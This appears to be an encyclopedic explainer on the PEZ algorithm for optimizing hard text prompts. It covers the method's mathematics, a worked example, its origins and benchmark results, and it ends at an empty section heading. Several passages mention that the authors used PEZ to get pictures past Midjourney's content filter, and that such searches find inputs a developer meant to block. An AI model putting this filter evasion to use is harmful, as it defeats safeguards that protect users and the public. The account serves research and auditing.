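# Hard Prompts Made Easy: the University of Maryland's PEZ method for optimizing text prompts

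## The paper and the problem it addressed

PEZ is an algorithm that writes prompts, the short texts people use to instruct a language model or an image generator. People who write prompts by hand work by trial and error. PEZ turns this into a numerical search. The user supplies a goal, such as a picture to imitate, and the algorithm adjusts a short string of words and word fragments to improve a score for that goal. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*. The name stands for "Hard Prompts made EaZy" and, according to the authors' readme file (copied on Replicate's *Hard Prompts Made Easy* page), was inspired by the PEZ candy dispenser.

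An artist can use this search to find words for a style known only from pictures. An auditor can use it to look for inputs that make a model produce what its developer meant to prevent, and an attacker can look for the same inputs to exploit them. Wen and colleagues offered PEZ to people with no knowledge of prompting, and they also used it to get a picture past the word filter of Midjourney, a commercial image generator. They also warned that learned prompts might draw harmful phrases or sensitive content out of a model's training data, although they had seen no instance of this.

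### Tokens, embeddings and gradient descent

Before a language model can process a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model on which the Maryland group tuned its language prompts, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model stores a row of numbers for each token, called its embedding. In the largest version of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each embedding holds 4,096 numbers. All later computation starts from these embeddings.

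A search also needs a measure of success. The loss is a single number that falls as the model's output gets closer to what the user wants. In a classification task, for example, the loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to the correct label. Calculus makes it possible to work out how the loss would respond to a slight increase in any one of the input numbers. These rates of change together form the gradient, and gradient descent uses them to lower the loss in small steps:

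P ← P − γ∇L(P)

Here P stands for the numbers being adjusted, L for the loss, ∇L(P) for the gradient of the loss at P, and γ for the learning rate, which sets the step size.

The rule works only on quantities that can change by small amounts. Embeddings can change this way, but tokens are entries in a list, and no token lies one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog". A small step away from the embedding of "cat" nearly always ends at a row of numbers that belongs to no token. Trying every combination is impractical, because a list of 50,000 tokens allows about 4 × 10³⁷ prompts of eight tokens.

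### Hard and soft prompts

A model receives a prompt of M tokens as M rows of d numbers, where d is the length of an embedding. In a hard prompt, every row must come from the model's embedding table, so a person can write the prompt as text. In a soft prompt, each row may be any list of d numbers, even if no token has that embedding. Soft prompts therefore turn a discrete optimization problem into a continuous one, so gradient descent applies directly.

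Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) set out the standard procedure in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. They noted that choosing real tokens required either manual search or search methods that did not use derivatives. They dropped the requirement that the prompt consist of tokens, kept every parameter of T5 fixed, and used gradient descent to change only a soft prompt in front of the input. A five-position prompt for the largest T5 has 20,480 adjustable numbers. With that model, soft prompts matched full retraining on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks. They did less well with smaller models. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to efficient ways of adapting models, gives about 10 billion parameters as the scale at which the method becomes comparable with full retraining.

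Soft prompts are thus much easier to optimize than hard prompts. Wen and colleagues called discovering hard prompts "a specialized alchemy" and discovering soft prompts "a mathematical science". Soft prompts can also be more accurate. In the Maryland group's tests on GPT-2 Large, a soft prompt sorted news articles into four topics with 92.8% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for the best hard prompt from any method. On the sentiment of film reviews, the figures were 93.4% and 88.3%.

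The argument for hard prompts is that people can edit text. A user can delete a word, add another, or join two prompts, and can often guess the effect beforehand, whereas nobody can revise a prompt made of 20,480 decimals in that way.

Hard prompts can also be used on different models. Each model has its own embedding table, with its own row length and arrangement of meanings, so a soft prompt for the largest T5 does not fit GPT-2 Large, whose rows hold 1,280 numbers. A hard prompt is text, so a second model can look up its own embeddings for it, though the prompt may not work there. In the sentiment task, PEZ prompts from GPT-2 Large raised average accuracy on all four larger models the group tried, though results varied considerably from prompt to prompt.

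Finally, users can't submit a soft prompt, unlike a hard prompt, through an API that accepts only text. An API is an interface through which other software sends requests, and many companies offer their models only this way.

### Why rounding a soft prompt fails

A soft prompt can be trained with gradient descent and then converted to text by projection, which replaces each row with the embedding of the nearest real token. But these tokens may have little to do with what the soft prompt does.

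Lester and colleagues saw part of the problem when they looked up the tokens closest to their trained prompts. They often found closely related words around a single position, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", which suggested that the prompts had learned something word-like. However, the tokens made little sense when read in order.

In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) asked whether a soft prompt could do one job while its nearest tokens described another. They trained soft prompts for five text-classification tasks on GPT-2 Large. The loss combined the error on the task with a penalty for distance from the embeddings of a text chosen in advance. They used 62 such texts, including 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large corpus. On four of the five tasks, the prompt's nearest tokens overlapped with the chosen text by 94% or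 more on average, and accuracy fell by no more than about 2% relative to an unconstrained soft prompt. One prompt sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy while its nearest tokens spelled out an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another classified sentiment about as well as an unconstrained prompt, while its nearest tokens spelled out a line of computer code.

Accuracy fell by about 1.5% on average whether the chosen text correctly described the task or was irrelevant to it.

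Geometry explains part of this. Each token's embedding is surrounded by a region of points that are closer to it than to any other token's embedding. Projection maps all of these points to that token, and Khashabi and colleagues proved that every such region contains infinitely many of them. The network's many layers can still respond very differently to points in the same region, so a soft prompt can encode a task while projecting to an unrelated sentence. Keeping the prompt close to an unrelated sentence reduced accuracy less in larger models. On film reviews, accuracy fell by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and by 0.2% in the largest.

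Wen and colleagues cite this work for the claim that projecting a finished soft prompt "strongly degrades performance". The experiment did not test this directly, since it measured the accuracy of the soft prompts and not of the text nearest to them. The inference is still reasonable, because if one sentence can be the projection of good soft prompts for five different tasks, that sentence can hardly contain what made each of them work.

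Khashabi and colleagues also warned that searching for readable prompts through continuous values may produce numbers that perform well but text that is irrelevant to the task. PEZ addresses half of this problem by measuring the loss at real tokens throughout the search, so the score applies to the text itself rather than to a nearby point. But it does not ensure that the text describes the task sensibly, and many PEZ prompts are partly gibberish. Other researchers have kept working on soft prompts that people can interpret; *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on the subject.

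### CLIP and image generators

Most of the PEZ paper concerns images, and its experiments depend on CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP has a text encoder and an image encoder, and each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers that defines a direction in space. OpenAI trained them on captioned images so that an image and its caption get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this similarity is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

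CLIP can score how well a text fits a picture without generating anything. Its text encoder starts from an embedding table, as a language model does, so gradients of the score can be computed for every position in a prompt. The encoder accepts at most 77 tokens.

A text-to-image diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges. A text encoder converts the user's prompt into numbers that steer each step. Developers commonly take this encoder from an existing model and leave it unchanged while they train the rest. Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator with public weights, uses the encoder from OpenCLIP-ViT/H, an open version of CLIP. The Maryland group mentions this on its demonstration page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, for users who want to try their prompts on the generator.

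The shared encoder saves a great deal of computation. A prompt that scores well with OpenCLIP has the same internal representation in Stable Diffusion 2, so the search can run on the encoders alone, without the image generator. In 2022, Rinon Gal and colleagues had optimized a soft prompt through the diffusion model itself. Wen and colleagues judged that this approach was effective but very computationally intensive, and that its prompts were neither interpretable nor portable.

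### Authors, funding and versions

Yuxin Wen and Neel Jain contributed equally to *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023), which they wrote with John Kirchenbauer, Jonas Geiping and Tom Goldstein at the University of Maryland and Micah Goldblum at New York University. They posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 7 February 2023 and revised it on 1 June. They presented it as a poster in the main track of NeurIPS 2023, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

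In the preprint, the authors thanked the US Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Capital One Bank. The conference version's longer list includes a research programme of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, the Amazon Research Award program, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and the NSF's TRAILS institute. TRAILS, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, is a coalition of four academic institutions led by Maryland. According to Maryland Today's *$750K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-Led Coalition on Trustworthy AI*, it received $20 million from the NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to increase trust in AI through participatory research. The University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023) dates the launch to 4 May 2023, three months after the first version of the paper, so any support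 from TRAILS probably went to later work on it.

The preprint and the conference paper describe the same algorithm but present different uses for it. In the preprint, Wen and colleagues listed three contributions: the optimization scheme, its use for image prompts, and its use for text classification, where they wrote that PEZ outperformed other ways of optimizing text. Classification had a full section and a sentence in the abstract. The June revision added a section on safety concerns, but its abstract still presented classification as a main result and did not mention the filter.

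For the conference version, the authors moved the classification experiments to the appendix. They made evading Midjourney's filter the third contribution in place of those experiments and added it to the abstract. They also added tests of how sensitive PEZ is to the learning rate when it searches for image prompts, how quickly it converges, and how much it gains from several random starts.

The classification results may partly explain the change. PEZ beat the other hard-prompt methods by about two percentage points on news topics but only matched them on both sentiment tasks, and soft prompts did much better on all three. The paper included no such competitor for the filter result, which involved a product people were already using. Someone who has read only the arXiv abstract could easily miss that the paper demonstrated an attack.

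## How the PEZ algorithm works

PEZ keeps both a soft prompt, P, and its projection, the hard prompt P′. The algorithm computes the gradient at P′ and uses it to update P.

### The steps of the search

The user supplies a model whose parameters stay fixed, a loss L, a prompt length M, a learning rate γ and a number of rounds T. A classification task also needs example texts with their correct labels. As Wen and colleagues set it out, the search then runs like this:

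1. Pick M tokens at random and copy their embeddings into P.
2. Project P onto the vocabulary: P′ = Proj(P).
3. Draw a small batch of examples, combine a copy of P′ with each one, run the model, and compute the gradient at P′: g = ∇L(P′).
4. Apply that gradient to the soft prompt: P ← P − γg.
5. Return to step 2. After T rounds, project P one last time and output the tokens.

Step 4 is unusual because it updates P using the gradient of the loss at P′, which may be some distance from P. The algorithm never uses the loss at P itself.

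The loss of the projected prompt has no useful gradient with respect to P. A tiny change to P usually leaves the nearest tokens, and therefore the loss, unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. PEZ replaces this zero with the gradient at P′, as if projection had changed nothing. Researchers who train networks with rounded weights call this substitution a straight-through estimator. Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025), in *Beyond Discreteness*, describe it as a widely used but still informal heuristic with limited theory behind it.

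Each round requires one forward pass through the model, one backward pass for the gradient, and a nearest-neighbour lookup. For image prompts, the Maryland group ran 3,000 rounds at a learning rate of 0.1. They replaced the plain update in step 4 with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent that scales each number's update according to its recent gradients. The method is still in use. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reproduces the algorithm as one of three alternatives to a later optimizer, GCG.

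### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has one token, chosen from a vocabulary of three with the embeddings 0, 1 and 2. The loss for an embedding x is (x − 1.7)², which gives 2.89 for token 0, 0.49 for token 1 and 0.09 for token 2, so token 2 is the best choice. The gradient is 2(x − 1.7), the learning rate is 0.1, and the search starts at x = 0.

The obvious method takes a gradient step and immediately projects the result onto the nearest token. At 0 the gradient is −3.4, so the step leads to 0.34. The nearest token is still 0, so projection returns the search to 0, and every later step repeats this.

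PEZ computes the same first step but leaves the soft prompt at 0.34:

| Round | Token P′ | Gradient at P′ | New P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −3.4 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0 | −3.4 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.4 | 0.82 |
| 4 to 7 | 1 | −1.4 | 0.96, 1.10, 1.24, 1.38 |
| 8 | 1 | −1.4 | 1.52 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1 | −1.4 | 1.60 |

After eight rounds P has passed 1.5 and projects to token 2. The gradient at token 2 moves P down by 0.06 a round, and the gradient at token 1 moves it up by 0.14, so P hovers around 1.5. In the long run it projects to token 2 in seven rounds out of ten and to token 1 in the other three. If the search ended after round 9, the final projection would return token 1, even though P had projected to token 2, the better token, one round earlier.

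Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training*, analysed the same behaviour with a single rounded weight. Lowering the learning rate made the swings smaller but no less frequent. The oscillations also appeared in a real image classifier with 3-bit weights. The researchers made new versions of this network by picking randomly between the two values of each oscillating weight, and the best of these had a lower training loss than the network at the end of training.

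The published PEZ algorithm returns the last prompt it reaches, which may not be the best, so it helps to record the best prompt seen during the search. In *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) ran PEZ for 3,000 steps and kept the prompt with the highest CLIP similarity. In their classification tests, Wen and colleagues used early stopping and checked performance on 5,000 held-out examples every 100 steps, which also helps avoid ending with a worse prompt.

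### Its origin in networks with binary weights

The idea of a continuous copy comes from research on networks whose weights can take only a few values, which reduces memory use and simplifies arithmetic. *BinaryConnect* (Courbariaux, Bengio and David, 2015) restricted every weight to +1 or −1 whenever the network processed data, so that additions and subtractions could replace many multiplications. But a typical training update is far too small to turn −1 into +1, and PEZ later faced the same obstacle with tokens.

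They solved this by storing a real-valued copy of each weight. The network used only the signs of these copies to compute its outputs and gradients, while training added each small update to the copies. They wrote that the final binary weight can be pictured as the sign of the sum of many small changes.

Li, De and colleagues (2017), in *Training Quantized Nets*, expressed this as w ← w − α∇f(Q(w)), where Q rounds a weight to an allowed value and α is the learning rate. Replacing w with P and Q with projection gives the PEZ update. Tom Goldstein co-wrote both papers. Li and colleagues also explained that if training rounds each weight right after its update, and the updates are much smaller than the gap between allowed values, the weights may never leave their starting point.

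The PEZ paper imprecisely calls projection after every step "stochastic rounding". Li and colleagues use that name for a method that rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that depend on the distance. In the worked example, stochastic rounding would turn 0.34 into 1 about a third of the time, so the search would soon leave token 0. Projection to the nearest token is deterministic rounding, which fails more completely because it always turns 0.34 back into 0. The theorems about stochastic rounding in the 2017 paper therefore have little bearing on the prompt methods that PEZ competes with.

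Theory gives PEZ some indirect support. Jeong and colleagues point out that keeping the continuous variable lets small gradients add up without rounding cancelling them. They proved that, with enough data, the update finds the correct binary weights of a small two-layer network. When the labels contain noise, the search repeatedly reaches the correct weights and leaves them again, much as P does in the example. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (2026) cites other work that interprets such updates as forms of standard optimization algorithms and proves convergence for a generalization of BinaryConnect. None of these results covers a large language model with 50,000 irregularly spaced embeddings, so the case for using PEZ on prompts rests on experiments.

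### Other ways to search for tokens

Earlier methods kept the prompt in real tokens and used the gradient to choose replacements. *HotFlip*, by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), estimates the change in loss from replacing one token with another as g · (b − a), where a is the old token's embedding, b is the new token's embedding, and g is the gradient at a. A single forward and backward pass is enough to rank every possible swap.

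The estimate assumes the loss changes linearly between tokens, but tokens are often too far apart for that to be accurate. In the worked example, the estimate from token 0 correctly ranks token 2 as the best replacement. At token 2, however, the gradient is 0.6, so the formula predicts that returning to token 0 would lower the loss by 1.2, when it would actually raise the loss by 2.8.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, dealt with this by testing the candidates. Their method uses the gradient to shortlist 10 or 100 candidates for one position in the prompt, runs the model on each, and keeps the best. It returns the best prompt found during the whole search. Testing requires one extra forward pass per candidate. The method raised the accuracy of RoBERTa, a language model with 355 million parameters, on film-review sentiment to 91.4%, from 85.2% with a handwritten prompt.

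Wen and colleagues considered this too expensive and left the full method out of their comparison. They tried a version with a single candidate, found that another method did better, and used that one as their baseline. Its name, AutoPrompt-SGD, is misleading, because it has no shortlist and tests no swaps. It takes a gradient step and projects immediately:

P ← Proj(P − γ∇L(P))

This method stays at token 0 in the example. *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a simplified baseline for FluentPrompt, the paper's own method, which adds random noise before each projection and gradually reduces it. The noise made the prompts more varied and had little effect on average accuracy. FluentPrompt's loss also has a term that rewards readable text, and PEZ later included the same term.

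*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) describes GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), which does not use projection. GBDA gives each position in a text a probability for every token in the vocabulary and adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent. During the search, the model's input at each position is a weighted average of token embeddings. Random noise and a "temperature" setting control how close each average comes to a single token. After the search, GBDA samples real tokens from the learned probabilities.

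Such averages can have the same weakness as soft prompts. In the worked example, a blend of 30% token 1 and 70% token 2 gives 1.7 and a loss of zero, which neither token can achieve alone. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that some samples may fail even after a successful optimization, so they drew several and checked each one. GBDA also adjusts more numbers than PEZ. With a vocabulary of 50,000, an eight-token prompt needs 400,000 probabilities, compared with 10,240 numbers for a PEZ prompt on GPT-2 Large. The PEZ paper cites GBDA but does not test it.

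### Sensitivity to the learning rate

Projecting after every step can work if the steps are large enough. In the worked example, with a learning rate of 0.4, the first step moves the search from token 0 to 1.36, which projects to token 1. The second step moves it to 1.56, which projects to token 2. The third moves it to 1.76, which projects back to token 2, so the search stays there. At this setting, the simpler method does better than PEZ, which keeps switching between tokens 1 and 2.

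A suitable learning rate for the simpler method is hard to find. In the example, the method settles on token 2 only if the learning rate is between about 0.36 and 0.83. Below that range it stops at token 0 or token 1, and above it the search jumps back and forth. The range also depends on the distances between embeddings and the scale of the loss, so multiplying the loss by ten would make the suitable learning rates ten times smaller. PEZ still reaches token 2 at low learning rates, but more slowly. At a learning rate of 0.001, it would take about 860 rounds.

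The conference version of the PEZ paper reports a test of this on image prompts, with learning rates from 0.001 to 100. PEZ scored reliably across the whole range. AutoPrompt-SGD and FluentPrompt were sensitive to the learning rate, and at low rates their prompts scored little better than random ones. This matches the mechanism in the example and is the clearest evidence that the continuous copy works as intended.

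A user can apply PEZ to a new model without first searching for a workable learning rate. *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which uses PEZ as a baseline for classifying images, closely follows the original settings and keeps the learning rate at 0.1. But robustness to the learning rate doesn't guarantee a better final prompt, and the classification tests suggest that a carefully tuned competing method may do just as well.

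### Text classification

Wen and colleagues tested PEZ on three datasets: SST-2 (film reviews) and Amazon Polarity (product reviews), both labelled positive or negative, and AG News (articles on four topics). They placed a ten-token prompt before each text and a short template after it, such as "It was", and compared the probabilities that GPT-2 Large assigned to the label words. They chose each method's learning rate from three options, which were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for PEZ and 1, 3 and 10 for the two methods that project after every step.

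The loss included a fluency term:

L = (1 − λ) L_task + λ L_fluency

L_task is the error on the classification task. L_fluency is the negative logarithm of the probability that the language model assigns to the prompt, with each token conditioned on those before it. It is low for predictable text and high for strings of unrelated fragments. The group set λ to 0.003, following Shi and colleagues, so the task error dominated. They used the fluency term with all the hard-prompt methods and also ran PEZ without it.

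| Accuracy (%) | SST-2 | Amazon | AG News | SST-2, moved to OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template alone | 80.8 | – | 58.3 | 58.7 |
| AutoPrompt-SGD | 87.6 | 87.8 | 74.4 | 65.3 |
| FluentPrompt | 88.3 | 87.4 | 74.6 | 61.7 |
| PEZ, no fluency term | 88.1 | 87.7 | 77.1 | 71.7 |
| PEZ, fluency term | 88.1 | 87.8 | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Soft prompt | 93.4 | 94.7 | 92.8 | cannot transfer |

PEZ led the other hard-prompt methods only on AG News, and that lead is uncertain. Shi and colleagues reported 76.4% for ten-token FluentPrompt prompts on the same model and dataset, almost two points more than the Maryland group obtained with FluentPrompt. The two groups' training settings differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap between PEZ and a well-tuned FluentPrompt may be less than one point.

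Hard prompts are less accurate than soft prompts partly because they must use real tokens, which give the search far fewer options. The tests cannot show how much of the gap a better discrete optimizer could close, because nobody knows the accuracy of the best possible ten-token prompt.

The fluency term had almost no effect on PEZ's accuracy on GPT-2 Large, and it did not produce fluent English. One prompt for film reviews contained "This energetic screenplay" among words run together without spaces. Shi and colleagues had more success with the fluency term. One of their five-token prompts reached 87.5% accuracy on SST-2 with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model) of 13. A prompt from AutoPrompt-SGD was equally accurate but had a perplexity above a million.

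PEZ also worked with very little data. In another test on AG News, the Maryland group trained three-token prompts on two or four examples per topic, with a held-out set of the same size, and repeated this 100 times. With the fluency term, average accuracy was 70.9% for two examples and 74.2% for four, compared with 58.3% for the template alone. Each run took about five minutes. Soft prompts reached 74.9% and 79.9%, a much smaller advantage than they had with the full training set. Hard prompts apparently gain little from extra data once they have a few examples, but the three tokens came after the text rather than before it, which may account for part of the difference. The group did not run the other hard-prompt methods on this test.

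In the language experiments, PEZ had its clearest lead when prompts were transferred to other models. The researchers tested the five best SST-2 prompts from each method on four larger models. On OPT-6.7B, a Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters, PEZ prompts with the fluency term averaged 72.4% accuracy, seven points above AutoPrompt-SGD and almost 14 above the template alone. Variation among the five prompts would not easily explain a lead that large. On GPT-2 XL, PEZ was only about one point ahead of FluentPrompt, and individual prompts varied by far more than that.

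The 14-point gain partly reflects a low starting point. With the template alone, OPT-6.7B was 58.7% accurate, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Even with the PEZ prompts, it classified reviews less accurately than GPT-2 Large did with the template alone. The prompts kept some useful information about the task when transferred to OPT-6.7B, but they were much less accurate than on GPT-2 Large.

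Fluency may help prompts transfer between models, as the group proposed, but the evidence is thin. The fluency term added less than a point on OPT-6.7B. When the group moved AG News prompts to GPT-2 XL, PEZ averaged 67.6% with the term and 59.5% without it, and the version without it fell behind both competitors. Scores without the term had a standard deviation of 8.6 points, so a few poor prompts could account for much of the gap.

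## Recovering a prompt from an image

Researchers use "prompt inversion" for three different aims: finding a text whose CLIP vector points in nearly the same direction as the image's (vector matching), finding a text from which a generator produces a similar picture (image reconstruction), and finding the text that someone originally typed to make the picture (wording recovery). A prompt can do well on one of these and badly on another. PEZ optimizes for vector matching, but Wen and colleagues judged it by image reconstruction. They did not measure wording recovery, although one of their datasets came with the original prompts.

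### The CLIP objective

For a target image x, PEZ minimizes

L(P, x) = 1 − S(f(P), g(x))

Here f is CLIP's text encoder, g is its image encoder, and S is cosine similarity. The image vector g(x) stays fixed throughout the search, so each round only runs the text encoder forwards and backwards.

Searching through the image generator would take far more computation. At the Maryland group's settings, Stable Diffusion 2 takes 25 denoising steps to make one picture, and the gradient would have to pass back through all of them. The same prompt also produces a different picture when the starting noise changes, so one picture is an unreliable measure of a prompt. Williams and colleagues estimated that an optimizer that tests many candidate prompts would need at least 512 images per step.

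PEZ saves computation by optimizing the prompt with CLIP rather than through the image generator. This assumes that text close to the image in CLIP's embedding space will also make the generator produce a similar image.

### Image similarity on four datasets

Wen and colleagues sampled 100 images from each of four collections: LAION (images from the web), MS COCO (photographs of everyday scenes), Celeb-A (celebrity portraits) and Lexica.art (AI-generated paintings). For each image, PEZ ran for 3,000 steps and returned eight tokens, from which Stable Diffusion 2 generated a picture. A larger CLIP model, not used in the search, then measured how similar this picture was to the original. The group averaged these scores over five runs.

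"Hard Prompts Made Easy" compares PEZ with other optimizers and with CLIP Interrogator, an open-source tool. CLIP Interrogator writes a caption with BLIP, an image-captioning model, and then adds the keywords that best fit the image according to CLIP, until the prompt reaches the encoder's limit of 77 tokens. Its keyword bank contains 5,265 artist names and 100,970 phrases from prompt engineering.

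| CLIP score | Tokens | LAION | MS COCO | Celeb-A | Lexica.art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.677 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| AutoPrompt-SGD | 8 | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.702 |
| FluentPrompt | 8 | 0.688 | 0.671 | 0.583 | 0.702 |
| PEZ, best of five starts | 8 | 0.705 | 0.692 | 0.614 | 0.722 |
| PEZ, keyword bank only | 8 | 0.702 | 0.689 | 0.629 | 0.740 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
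| CLIP Interrogator, no caption | about 77 | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.737 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
| Soft prompt | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |

PEZ beat AutoPrompt-SGD by 0.007 to 0.009 on every dataset. These gaps are small but larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was at most 0.003 for either method. On LAION and MS COCO, PEZ's eight-token prompts scored close to CLIP Interrogator's 77-token prompts, and choosing the lowest-loss prompt from five random starts closed most or all of the remaining gap.

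CLIP Interrogator's score on LAION fell to 0.539 when it was limited to eight tokens. This comparison puts the tool at a disadvantage, because the limit probably cuts many captions short and leaves no room for keywords. In tests by Williams and colleagues, captions from BLIP-2, the successor to BLIP, averaged 10.6 tokens. PEZ evidently fits more into a few tokens, but a user with 77 available has no reason to use only eight.

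CLIP Interrogator had its largest lead on Lexica.art, where its keyword bank already contained most of the phrases in the original prompts. When the Maryland group restricted PEZ to tokens from this bank, PEZ's score rose from 0.711 to 0.740, slightly above the 0.737 that CLIP Interrogator scored without its caption. Much of CLIP Interrogator's lead on Lexica.art therefore came from its keyword bank.

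On Celeb-A, PEZ scored 0.602 and CLIP Interrogator scored 0.558. The group attributed the gap to the bank having too few words for real faces. Their ablation doesn't fit this explanation well, because restricting PEZ to the same bank raised its score to 0.629. Removing the caption also raised CLIP Interrogator's score, so the caption was probably part of the problem.

The soft prompt scored far below PEZ on every dataset, even though Stable Diffusion 2 uses the same text encoder as the search. In text classification, soft prompts had been the most accurate. The results probably reversed because CLIP reduces a text to one vector, while Stable Diffusion uses the encoder's output at every position. A soft prompt can produce an excellent summary vector while the other outputs are unlike anything the generator was trained on. PEZ builds its prompts from real tokens, which limits this mismatch.

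### Why longer prompts stop helping

The Maryland group also varied the prompt length from 4 to 64 tokens. The loss kept falling as prompts got longer, but the CLIP score of the generated images peaked at about 16 tokens. Wen and colleagues called this overfitting. Each extra token gives the search another way to move the text vector towards the image vector, and some of these ways exploit quirks of the encoder without improving the picture.

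Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern when they ran PEZ for *Visually Guided Decoding*. On LAION, image similarity fell from 0.538 with 16 tokens to 0.530 with 32 and 0.507 with 64. Their own method, VGD, has a language model propose each next token and uses CLIP to choose among the proposals. Its similarity rose with length, from 0.484 to 0.511. CLIP Interrogator also improved steadily between 8 and 77 tokens. Stable Diffusion can therefore use long prompts, and PEZ's decline comes from the tokens its unconstrained search selects.

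### Style transfer, concatenation and distillation

PEZ can also search for one prompt that fits several images in the same style. The group inserted such prompts into templates like "a tiger in the style of {}" to apply the style to a new subject. They also joined prompts learned from unrelated images, such as painted horses on a beach and a sunset in a forest, to get a picture that combined both. For these two uses, the paper gives example pictures but no measurements.

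Prompt distillation shortens an existing prompt and needs no image. The loss becomes 1 − S(f(P_target), f(P)), where P_target is the long prompt and P is the shorter prompt. CLIP scores stayed high even when the shorter prompt had less than 30% of the original's tokens. Distillation suits handwritten prompts for art generators because those prompts often contain many near-synonyms for "highly detailed".

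### How readable the prompts are

Wen and colleagues describe their prompts as human-readable, though with some gibberish. The main subject is often easy to find. For example, a prompt for a picture of a campfire under the stars contains "milkyway" and "campfire". Some prompts use emojis, which can convey a colour or an object in a single token.

One prompt, for a surfer inside a wave, reads "translucent abyss assaulted surfing featured regrann nbappinterest". The group found that "assaulted" and "nbappinterest" were unnecessary. "Regrann", which is not a recognized word and has no obvious connection with the picture, was indispensable because it helped keep a second person out of the scene and the surfboard in one piece. Users can't tell which words matter by reading the prompt, so to edit it they have to delete tokens one at a time and look at the results.

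The group called such tokens a "secret language", a phrase others had used for something different. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) asked OpenAI's image generator for scenes with subtitles, then used the nonsense text in the pictures as new prompts. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" often produced birds, and another phrase produced bugs or pests about half the time. These prompts were entirely nonsense, whereas PEZ prompts usually combine meaningful words with tokens whose effect is hard to guess. The two findings may have a common cause. Daras and Dimakis conjectured that their phrases had CLIP vectors close to those of ordinary words, and suggested looking for more by attacking CLIP directly, which is the kind of search PEZ carries out.

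Kim and colleagues offered a reason why inverted prompts read so strangely. By Bayes' theorem, the text T that makes an image I most probable is the one that maximizes

P(T | I) / P(T)

The numerator is the probability of the text given the image, and the denominator is the text's overall probability. Suppose an ordinary caption has a probability of 1 in 100 for an image and 1 in 1,000 overall, which gives a ratio of 10. An odd phrase with probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million has a ratio of 100, so it scores higher even though the ordinary caption is a hundred times more likely for the image. This argument applies to PEZ to the extent that CLIP similarity tracks the probability of the image given the text.

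Odd wording weakens one of the main arguments for hard prompts, that people can edit them. Kim and colleagues made small changes to learned prompts, such as swapping one season or species for another. The pictures from VGD prompts changed to match, while those from PEZ prompts often did not.

### Does CLIP similarity predict image similarity?

Williams and colleagues tested all three aims together. They took 100 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion, generated ten images from each, and used seven methods to recover a prompt from each image. The methods included PEZ, a random search, BLIP-2 captions, and PRISM, in which a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) repeatedly revises a prompt based on the images that prompt produces.

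On vector matching, every discrete optimizer beat the captions and PRISM. They even beat the original prompts, the very texts that had produced the images. A measure that ranks PEZ's gibberish above the true prompt is a poor guide to wording recovery, and it proved a poor guide to image reconstruction as well:

| | FID (lower is better) | KID (lower is better) | Similarity to original wording |
|---|---|---|---|
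| Original prompts | 209.8 | −0.001 | – |
| PRISM | 262.0 | 0.0385 | 0.440 |
| BLIP-2 captions | 270.1 | 0.0489 | 0.397 |
| PEZ | 280.4 | 0.0482 | 0.346 |

FID and KID measure how far apart two sets of images are. Williams and colleagues concluded that captions from well-trained captioners often produce images closer to the originals than prompts from discrete optimizers do. BLIP-2 scored better than PEZ on FID, but PEZ scored very slightly better on KID, so the conclusion is not clear-cut for these two. Still, BLIP-2 matched PEZ without running a search for each image, and it wrote in English. PEZ did better than random search and GCG on image similarity and took less time than either.

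For one picture of a goblin, PEZ found "smiling", "creepy" and "orc", and BLIP-2 described a green troll in a tree. Neither recovered the three artists named in the original prompt. Some of the prompt's wording may have left no trace in the image, in which case no method could recover it. *PROVE* (Mallick, Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) later tested eight methods, not including PEZ, on Lexica.art prompts. The best reached a similarity of only 0.49 to the original wording.

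### Searching through the generator

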